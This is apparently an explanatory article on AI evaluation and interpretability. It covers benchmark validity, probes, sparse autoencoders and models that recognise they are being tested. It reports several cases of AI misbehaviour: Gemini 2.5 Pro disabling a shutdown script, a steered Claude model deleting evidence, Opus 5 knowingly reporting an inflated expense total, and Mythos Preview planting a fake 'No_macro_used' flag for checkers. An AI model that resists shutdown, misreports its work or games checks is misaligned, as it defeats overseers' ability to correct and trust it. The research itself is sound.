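AI systems still combine great skill with elementary mistakes. In November 2026, OpenAI's AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It also found a new kind of efficient algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best solution under constraints such as limited money or materials. Sophie Huiberts calls these the two big open problems in optimisation.

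Yet NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections. In October, 14 per cent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit that ran the test reported comparable results on the ordinary website.

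This comparison is not entirely fair, because a brilliant mathematician may not know when the polls close either, and the mathematical results do not come from the consumer chatbots in the test. But a sensible mathematician would admit to not knowing, and models differ greatly in how often they admit it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) gives a November figure of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) gives October figures of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

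These are all among the strongest models available, so high general ability evidently doesn't determine how often a model guesses. A buyer who cares about guessing has to measure it separately.

### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

A tester could work out which abilities a new task needs and whether the model has enough of each, instead of testing the model on every task separately. Zhou and colleagues present a method for doing this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026).

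"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" describes 18 scales for rating what a test question demands. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person. Each scale has written descriptions of its levels, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for a very high one. A language model, GPT-4o, used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. Each question also has a separate score for how hard it is to guess.

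The next step is to measure a model's abilities. For each scale, the researchers group the questions by level, leaving out any question that makes a higher demand on another scale. They then calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve, which has roughly the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where d is the demand, k is how steeply success falls as demand rises, and a is the model's ability. When d = a, the model succeeds half the time. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1, in its version with 405 billion weights, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Its average score on the questions behind that figure was 62 per cent. Adding many more of the hardest questions would bring the average below 40 per cent, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

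Comparing a model's abilities with a test's demands can explain results that otherwise seem contradictory. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K but 13.3 per cent on a set of olympiad problems, though both benchmarks supposedly measure mathematical reasoning. The model has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in three kinds of reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands no more than level 2 on any of those scales, while the olympiad problems demand about 4 or 5.

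To predict success on individual questions, the researchers train a simple statistical program on a model's past results. It takes the 18 ratings and the guessing number for a question, and estimates the model's chance of answering correctly. They compared it with two programs that work directly from the wording of the question. The figures below are averages over 15 models, and give the AUC, here the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher predicted chance than one it gets wrong:

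| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Specially trained language model | Program using word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings help most on unfamiliar benchmarks, where one of the alternatives did no better than chance. Even there, the predicted chances of success differed from actual success rates by only about 4 percentage points on average. But an AUC of 0.75 means that the program ranks one in four such pairs wrongly. The predictions could help a company choose a model for a job, but they are far too imprecise to rule out rare failures. Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, reports about 88 per cent accuracy on new tasks for two models. This seems to be a mistake, since the paper's figure of 0.88 is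 GPT-4o's AUC on familiar tasks.

The method also worked less well for the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1. On new benchmarks, the AUC was 0.71 for o1 and 0.83 for GPT-4o, partly because too few questions were hard enough to show where o1 would fail. Models in late 2026 are much stronger than o1, so the scales need harder levels and new questions. The scales also cover only text tasks and do not yet measure tendencies such as dishonesty.

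A more basic problem is that the scales describe demands in human terms. People can easily recognise that a ring of stones is in danger, so a similar scale for Go would probably rate this task as easy and predict that KataGo would succeed. The method can predict failures on tasks that require more of a known ability, but it is likely to miss a weakness that doesn't match any human idea of difficulty.

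The ratings also allow a more precise check of construct validity than expert review. Zhou and colleagues asked whether each benchmark covers a wide range of demands on the abilities it is meant to measure, while demanding little of other abilities. None of the 20 did both well. MedCalcBench, for instance, is meant to measure medical calculation, but its questions varied mainly in how much searching through patient information they required. The exact results depend on the thresholds the researchers chose and on how they matched each benchmark's stated aims to their own scales.

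### Benchmark scores and real work

Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 31 per cent of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Programming is one field where researchers have made that comparison directly.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to review fixes that had passed. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Code that passes the tests can still be hard to read or maintain, or break something else. The models dated from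 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would. The result therefore shows that passing tests doesn't guarantee acceptable code at the first attempt, but it doesn't establish what the models could eventually achieve.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) measured usefulness more directly, through a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Today's tools are far more capable, so this figure doesn't show how useful they are now. But the programmers had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. A company that relies on its staff's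 impressions to judge whether a high-scoring model is useful could make the same mistake.

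## How a model's insides are examined, and how far the findings can be trusted

KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for years because ordinary play rarely exposed it. Researchers who examine a model's internals hope to find such faults without having to guess which test would reveal them. Some of their methods support much stronger claims than others, and several methods that looked convincing later failed simple checks.

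### Input attribution

Input attribution takes one input and the model's answer, and scores each part of the input for how much it influenced that answer. The heatmaps in the X-ray studies came from methods of this kind. The simplest version calculates how the answer would change if one pixel became slightly brighter:

influence of pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

where S is the model's score for its answer and xᵢ is the brightness of the pixel.

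As Barez and colleagues explain, attribution methods show which parts of the input matter but not what the model does with them. A heatmap that highlights a lung doesn't show whether the network responded to a shadow there or a chest tube. Different attribution methods can also give quite different explanations of the same answer.

Some of the maps hardly depend on what the model has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer after another. This erased what the network had learned, so a map of the reasons for its output should have changed greatly. Plain gradient maps like the one above did change, but the maps from some other popular methods barely did and still outlined the object in the picture. Those methods were mostly detecting edges, which a simple image filter can do without a trained network.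 People had found the maps convincing because they outlined the object that people expected the network to rely on.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. Researchers record the activations in one layer for many inputs, label each input by whether it has some property, and train the probe to predict the label. The model itself doesn't change. For activations x₁ to xₙ, a linear probe calculates

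P(property) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

where the probe learns the weights w₁ to wₙ and the number b. Suppose a probe for harmful requests reads two activations and has learned the weights 2 and −1, with b = −1. For a request that produces activations of 3 and 1, the sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and the probability of harm is 98 per cent. If the activations are 1 and 2, the sum is −1 and the probability is 27 per cent.

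Probes this simple can work very well. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, a small language model. They tested the probes on other collections of requests, including some with jailbreaks kept out of the training data. The tests also included harmless tasks that contained harmful text, such as repeating a dangerous request in capital letters. The probes were nearly perfect even on this new material, and they took very little compute to run.

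A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. The heatmaps of Zech's hospital-identifying network had the same limitation. The probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies the property. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues tested two published deception probes on models that were openly saying false things (*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, 2026). The models were being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only", speaking as a medieval peasant or rehearsing an actor's lines. The probes often classified these statements as deceptive. A company using them to detect deception would therefore get many false alarms, and it would be wrong to treat their output as a measure of intent.

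### Changing the internals

Researchers can test whether a model uses an activation by changing it and watching the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes three common ways to do this: setting the activation to zero, replacing it with its average over many inputs, or replacing it with the activation from a different input. The first two are forms of ablation, and the last is usually called patching.

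The made-up hospital with the portable scanners can illustrate patching. Suppose its network has one unit, A, that equals 1 when there is a shadow on the lung, and another, B, that equals 1 when the image came from a portable scanner. The network diagnoses pneumonia if this score is above zero:

score = A + 3B − 2

A researcher runs the network on Ann, who has only the shadow, and Bob, who has only the portable scan, and then reruns it on Ann's image with one of Bob's activations in place of hers:

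| Run | A | B | Score | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | −1 | No pneumonia |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | Pneumonia |
| Ann with Bob's A | 0 | 0 | −2 | No pneumonia |
| Ann with Bob's B | 1 | 1 | 2 | Pneumonia |

Only the scanner unit changes Ann's diagnosis, so the difference between the two patients' results comes from the scanner.

Cirillo and colleagues did the same with a real network that identifies sounds. It correctly recognised one recording as a vacuum cleaner and another as rain. They ran it on the rain again, but replaced the output of one part of its first layer with the output from the vacuum cleaner recording. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Replacing the output of the same part of the second or third layer also changed the answer, but replacing it in later layers did not. This shows where the network carries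 the information that separates the two sounds, but not what those layers calculate.

Ablation can also miss a cause that has a backup. If the hospital's score were 3A + 3B − 2, a patient with a shadow and a portable scan would score 4. Setting either unit to zero would lower the score to 1 but leave the diagnosis unchanged, so a researcher who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Barez and colleagues mention a similar problem in language models, the hydra effect, in which other components make up for one that researchers have removed.

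Steering changes a whole direction in the activations instead of a single unit. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, researchers can add more of v or remove it completely:

h′ = h + αv  or  h′ = h − (h·v)v

where α sets the strength and h·v is the amount of v already present. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a 2024 study of refusals. Its researchers found a direction in several language models that seemed to control whether the model refuses a request. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general tests stayed about the same. That last check matters because a damaged model might also stop refusing.

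Lee and colleagues report that steering often works on some inputs but fails or has side effects on others. A direction that predicts a behaviour well often isn't the best one for changing it. So a probe may still be useful when steering fails, but developers can't rely on a successful probe to show them how to fix the model.

Even a clean causal result can be misleading. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried their field's methods on something people already understood completely, a microprocessor from early home computers. They ran three video games on a simulation of the chip and disabled its transistors one by one. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, because they did simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that were essential to that game and not the others. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong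 transistor". Jonas and Kording could recognize the mistake because they had the chip's design, but nobody has such a design for a language model.

### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods need a researcher to choose what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find a model's concepts without that help, and they produced the 30 million concepts that Amodei mentions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, turned 2,304 activations into 73,728 possible features, with typically 80 to 320 active at a time. In the standard version, for activations x, the features z and the reconstruction x̂ are

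z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most and give it a label, such as "legal terminology" or "DNA sequences".

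Researchers hope that features which rebuild the activations well are the ones the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They made 3,200 features, combined about 20 at a time into lists of 100 activations, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these lists. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoders accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. A sparse autoencoder may therefore miss a rare and dangerous concept even when it rebuilds the activations well.

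The researchers then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed an important part at random values or kept it close to them:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated score for how interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
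| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison shows that good scores on these measures are weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. It does not show that the features are meaningless, because the partly random versions still learned a good deal. One kind could move each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees from its random start.

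Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful requests. They expected a detector built from a few clear concepts to handle new jailbreaks better than an ordinary linear probe, because it would have fewer chances to learn a shortcut. But a detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data, and one using about twenty features fitted it well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had apparently lost relevant information.

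The features did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless requests in the training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. The researchers removed this shortcut before training the final probes. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study of the same question on many data sets, found that simpler methods could uncover such problems about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, reports that promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough method for comparison.

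### Tracing circuits

Circuit tracing tries to show which internal components led a model to its next word on one prompt, and how those components influenced each other. The result is a diagram, such as the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Researchers then test the diagram by ablating or patching the components it shows.

A good circuit supports a stronger claim than a probe or a single ablation, because it describes several steps that all have to behave as predicted. But circuits are hard to find and usually incomplete. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods explain how a model chooses a single word, while the behaviour people worry about may unfold over thousands of words. Some methods also replace parts of the model with a more readable stand-in, and the resulting circuit may describe the stand-in better than the original. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their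 tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

More than one circuit may fit the same behaviour, just as several rules fitted the hospital's data. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which interpretability methods produced plausible explanations even for random networks, which had learned nothing. Researchers can guard against this by also running their method on a random network, and by testing whether the circuit predicts the model's answers to new prompts.

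### Putting activations into words

The newest tools use a language model to describe activations in plain English. Researchers insert the activations of the model they are studying into a second model, which may be a copy of the first, and ask the second model about them. The answers are easy to read but may not be about the first model at all.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such tools on simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the input. They compared the tools with a describing model that received the original text but no activations. With Meta's Llama 3.1, the better tool and the text-only model were each right 64 per cent of the time. With Ministral, the tool scored 61 per cent and the text-only model 68 per cent. When the describing models knew facts that the examined model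 didn't, they often answered from their own knowledge, so a user would have credited the examined model with knowledge it lacked.

Natural language autoencoders, a more recent design, have a built-in check. One model describes an activation in English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. According to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), both models first learn from descriptions written by a third model, then train together to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible.

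Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this training rewards descriptions for identifying the activation, whether or not they are true. If the two models came to use "a poem about the sea" for activations about tax fraud, the round trip would succeed but the reader would be misled. Starting from sensible descriptions makes this unlikely, but it doesn't rule out smaller errors. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, report that existing tools sometimes leave things out or make things up. These descriptions are best treated as leads to test with another method.

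### The model's own written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is part of the model's output, so reading it is a form of behavioural evaluation rather than a look inside the model. The text may not reflect what drove the answer.

A model's written reasoning often leaves out something important. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues biased the prompts they gave to two models, for example by suggesting an answer or by showing worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The biases lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned them and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers. In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, adding a hint to each question and looking at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7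 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

Models can also describe their methods wrongly. When Anthropic's researchers traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made the same kind of mistake when they explained their choice of stockings. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) concludes that written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what happens inside the model and calls for checks on the mechanism itself.

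These experiments used small hints and easy sums, which a model can handle without writing anything down. On a problem near the limit of its ability, it probably needs the text to keep track of intermediate steps, so the text is more likely to include the reasoning that matters. Written reasoning can also suggest an explanation for researchers to test. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) describes how his team at Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish its mathematics problems and allow the shutdown. The team could test this without examining the model's activations. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then always complied.

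### Useful tools or complete understanding

That investigation reflects a change of direction at Google DeepMind. Its interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. In December 2025 Nanda announced that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, because progress had been disappointing and most existing methods worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act on their own. The team would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure success on a concrete task, such as finding a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. It would try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't involve the internals. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody was looking for, but thinks researchers who already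 know what they want to study are usually better off collecting examples of it.

Nanda had lowered expectations earlier that year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, written partly in response to Amodei's essay. He had once shared the view that only interpretability could reliably reveal deception, since a model's internal processes would be much harder to fake than its answers. He now thought this view applied a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability. Today's interpretability tools make errors, and there is no list of a model's true concepts to check them against. Above all, he doubted that anyone could prove a model was not deceptive, because a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows how much of a model one would have to understand to be sure.

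This is a serious problem for the case for looking inside a model. Barez and colleagues say one of the main reasons to study a model's mechanisms is to confirm that a capability is absent, because behavioural tests can only show that a capability is present. They are right about the tests, but that doesn't mean the available internal methods can do any better. One reader of Nanda's essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and exclude anything hidden in the rest. Another reader replied that the explanations so far captured about 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain.

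Nanda still thought that internal evidence could catch some problems that behavioural tests miss, because the two are likely to fail in different ways. His forecast applied to methods developed by human researchers, and he said he could not predict what large numbers of AI systems doing research might achieve. That exception matters more now than in 2025, because AI systems do a growing share of research.

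In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues that researchers should keep trying to understand models completely. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small, possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger can show at once that the programmer's assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and developers who know why a safety technique works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

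Gao thinks progress is measurable. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit they found contained over two dozen attention heads, components that each carry 64 channels of information between words. Gao's team has since explained behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. But the team had specially trained its models to have few connections, so the comparison is not quite fair, as Gao acknowledges. He also says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers can devise. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room for improvement, and admits that full understanding may be impossible.

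One commenter on Gao's essay argues that fully understanding a large model is impossible, at least for one person, because it contains more detail about the world than any human could hold. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. If the goal is only to give better answers than before, the commenter finds it hard to see how it differs from the pragmatic one. The commenter still wants some researchers to pursue Gao's programme, and Nanda agrees that part of the field should. They disagree mostly about how to divide people and time, which depends on how soon dangerous systems will arrive and whether an incomplete explanation becomes more useful steadily or only when it is nearly finished.

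### Matching claims to evidence

Whichever approach they take, researchers can avoid claiming more than they have found. Gupta and colleagues propose that every study of misbehaving AI should state which of three kinds of claim it makes, and support it with evidence of that kind:

| Kind of claim | What it states | Example: a chatbot that flatters its users |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | What the model does in a given setting, and how often | It agrees with 30 per cent of the false beliefs in a test |
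| Functional | What that behaviour leads to | People who use it come to hold more false beliefs |
| Causal | Why the behaviour happens | Removing a particular direction in the activations stops the flattery and leaves other abilities intact |

The functional claim in this made-up example needs a study of real people, and the causal one needs an intervention and a check on other explanations. If the evidence doesn't support a claim, researchers should make a weaker one. For instance, if they have only shown that a probe predicts lies, they should not say they have found the model's intention to deceive.

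The three kinds do not have to be established in order. Researchers can establish what causes a behaviour without knowing whether it harms anyone. They also don't always need access to the model's internals to do this, because the cause may lie in the prompt or the training data. The shutdown experiment with Gemini gave causal evidence even though the team treated the model as a black box, while a heatmap or a probe by itself does not.

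Gupta and colleagues argue that behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring a model or investigating it further, and that functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting its use. They would ask for causal evidence when developers claim that a system is highly reliable and will remain so in new conditions. This puts much of the burden of proof on the people who want others to trust the system. It also responds to a possible criticism that strict standards give companies an excuse for inaction, as demands for more evidence once delayed the regulation of tobacco.

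## Models that recognise they are being tested

Anyone who claims that a model will stay reliable in new conditions has to assume that it behaves in tests roughly as it would elsewhere. That assumption is doubtful for current language models because they can often recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Amodei worries that a model might therefore pass a safety test only because it has noticed that it is being tested.

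Further testing helps find rare failures and failures on new kinds of input. But if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will only show more good behaviour, however it acts the rest of the time.

The total variation bound offers little protection here. Suppose someone shows a model equal numbers of test inputs and real ones, and it sorts a proportion a of them correctly. No method can sort more than (1 + d)/2 of them correctly on average, where d is the distance between the two mixes, so

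d ≥ 2a − 1

If a model can correctly tell tests from real use 90 per cent of the time, the two mixes are therefore at least 0.8 apart. The bound would then allow a system that never failed a test to fail in 80 per cent of real cases. In practice, a model may be able to tell tests from real use and still act the same way in both.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden objective, a goal it pursues only when it expects to get away with it. A test catches 90 per cent of such models and never wrongly accuses a harmless one. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would have a hidden objective. Five of those would pass, along with all 950 harmless models, so for a model that passes

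P(hidden objective | pass) = 5 / (5 + 950) ≈ 0.5%

Now suppose that every model with a hidden objective recognises the test and behaves well. All 50 pass:

P(hidden objective | pass) = 50 / (50 + 950) = 5%

The developer has learned nothing, although the test result looks exactly the same.

If only half of the 50 recognise the test, those 25 pass for that reason and 2.5 of the others also pass on average, which leaves a 2.8 per cent chance that a model that passes is one of the 50. Repeating the test helps very little. Even if each repeat independently catches 90 per cent of the models that do not recognise it, the 25 that do will always pass, so the chance never falls below 25/975, or 2.6 per cent. If no model recognised the test, running it three times would cut the chance to about 0.005 per cent.

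The value of a pass depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to pass, which evaluators cannot learn from the pass itself. Even a model with no hidden objective might be more careful when something reminds it of being tested, and its score would then overstate how careful it is in ordinary use.

### The first warnings

In earlier experiments, researchers deliberately trained models to hide some behaviour, and in some cases the behaviour survived safety training. This showed that a model could hide behaviour, but not that ordinary training would produce a model that does.

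In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked existing models to sort records of tests from records of real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models did far better than chance. People also did well, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives their AUC as 0.819. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working on another task.

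Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, often mentioned without being asked that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a document published with the model to describe its abilities and safety tests, reports on an automated audit in which another AI system invents scenarios and plays them out to look for bad behaviour. In about 13 per cent of the audit's transcripts, the model refused or objected because it suspected a test or a trick. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that an early version mentioned being tested in 16.6 per cent of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Yet when the institute asked the model directly to tell tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models. The model may have become more likely to mention its suspicions without becoming better at recognising tests.

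Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found that the early version never deceived strategically in its tests, while the comparison models did so in up to 12 per cent of cases on some tasks. But the new model also clearly mentioned being tested 58 per cent of the time. In at least some cases, it was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the good result.

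Anthropic still thought the model was safe. Most of the scenarios the model flagged as tests would have looked suspicious to a human reader, and it did not flag many less obvious ones. Staff who used early versions for real work also saw no surprising change in behaviour.

### Suppressing the awareness

Anthropic also tried to find out how the model would behave if it did not suspect a test. The researchers chose fourteen directions in its activations that seemed related to testing or unreality. One was a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "fake or suspicious content". Another was the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from one direction at a time and ran tests that offered it chances to misbehave:

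| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on direction | about 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In one scenario, the model has been leaking its employer's techniques to students and can delete the evidence without being recorded. Normally it refused emphatically and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed an internal direction related to testing, it deleted the evidence. This suggests that awareness of being tested can influence a model's behaviour even when its output doesn't mention a test.

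Steering may have damaged the model's judgement in some other way. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility, because the altered model deleted the files without any of the reasoning that usually accompanies such behaviour. To check, the researchers steered along ten random features with the same strength, and none produced a misaligned action. One or two bad actions in 100 would be hard to distinguish from zero, but eight or nine are not. The check is still imperfect, because a random feature may matter less to the model's reasoning than one active in the scenario.

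A different analysis avoided the objection by not altering the model. The researchers took 1,000 answers from an earlier version and looked only at those that did not mention a test. Some of the awareness features were slightly better than chance at predicting which of these answers were misaligned. This supports the idea that unstated awareness affects behaviour, but the features explained little of the difference between aligned and misaligned answers.

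Soon afterwards, Anthropic stopped relying on one set of its own tests. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, it withheld the full results of scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often said that it recognised these scenarios, and the company did not trust its behaviour there to be representative.

### Awareness that goes unstated

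A tester can set aside answers that mention a suspected test, but such mentions are a poor measure of how often a model recognises one. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the UK institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. When asked afterwards, however, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5.

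Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) looks for awareness of being tested in the model's activations, using a second model that puts them into words. Researchers applied this method to the activations just before each reply in the automated audit, after removing conversations that openly mentioned testing. They found no awareness in 83.0 per cent of the model's turns, unclear signs in 9.4 per cent and awareness in 7.6 per cent. In most of the turns with awareness, the model had not mentioned it. In about 2,700 turns of real work with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, they found unstated awareness in only seven and stated awareness in none.

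In one audit conversation, a credit union customer wanted to add a beneficiary to their accounts and hinted at planning suicide. The model gently mentioned crisis lines, and its written reasoning treated the customer as a real person in possible distress. A second model, describing the first model's activations, labelled the conversation an "AI safety test scenario". Such descriptions can include the second model's own guesses, and a probe for evaluation awareness agreed with them only weakly. The comparison with Claude Code is also uneven, because routine programming rarely resembles a crisis or a crime.

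The researchers then suppressed awareness of being tested in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model went along with more requests for misuse. Deception rose slightly, and suppression had little effect on power-seeking and self-preservation. Even so, the altered model behaved better overall than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, compared three ways of measuring the model's awareness of being tested. These were probes, descriptions of activations, and the model's own estimate, after each conversation, of how likely it was to have been a test. All three found a good deal of awareness in the audit and more in stranger scenarios, but they agreed only weakly on which conversations showed it. Anthropic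 could not tell whether the methods measured different kinds of awareness or were unreliable.

Suppression gave a less clear result this time. The researchers used three directions at a much lower strength to avoid damaging the model's output, and only one clearly reduced stated awareness and increased misaligned behaviour. Some unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, affected misaligned behaviour by a comparable amount. The effective direction came from descriptions of agents that act differently when nobody is watching, so it may have represented misconduct as well as testing. In the conversations that changed most, the model often wrote in its reasoning that there was a problem, then went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that awareness of being tested may do more to make the model act on its concerns than to make it notice them.

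Evidence from later system cards is also inconclusive. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly more stated awareness of being tested than in earlier models, but only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports less stated awareness than in the comparison models, and the company could not identify why. When researchers examined the model's activations in conversations that monitors had flagged, one of the most common findings was that it represented its task as something a grader would mark. The analysis of Opus 5's internals did not include a suppression experiment.

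### Performing for a grader

A model that expects a grader may also behave worse. While auditing expenses in one task, Opus 5 noticed that it was counting one receipt twice and wrote in its reasoning that it would point this out. According to the description of its activations, it was also considering that "the grader likely won't care", although the task had not mentioned a grader. Its final report gave the inflated total without the warning.

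Mythos Preview did something similar during training. It was told to complete a task without macros, but it used them and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True", that had no effect. According to the description of the model's activations, the variable was a signal to possible checkers. Anthropic did not test whether the thoughts in that description caused the behaviour.

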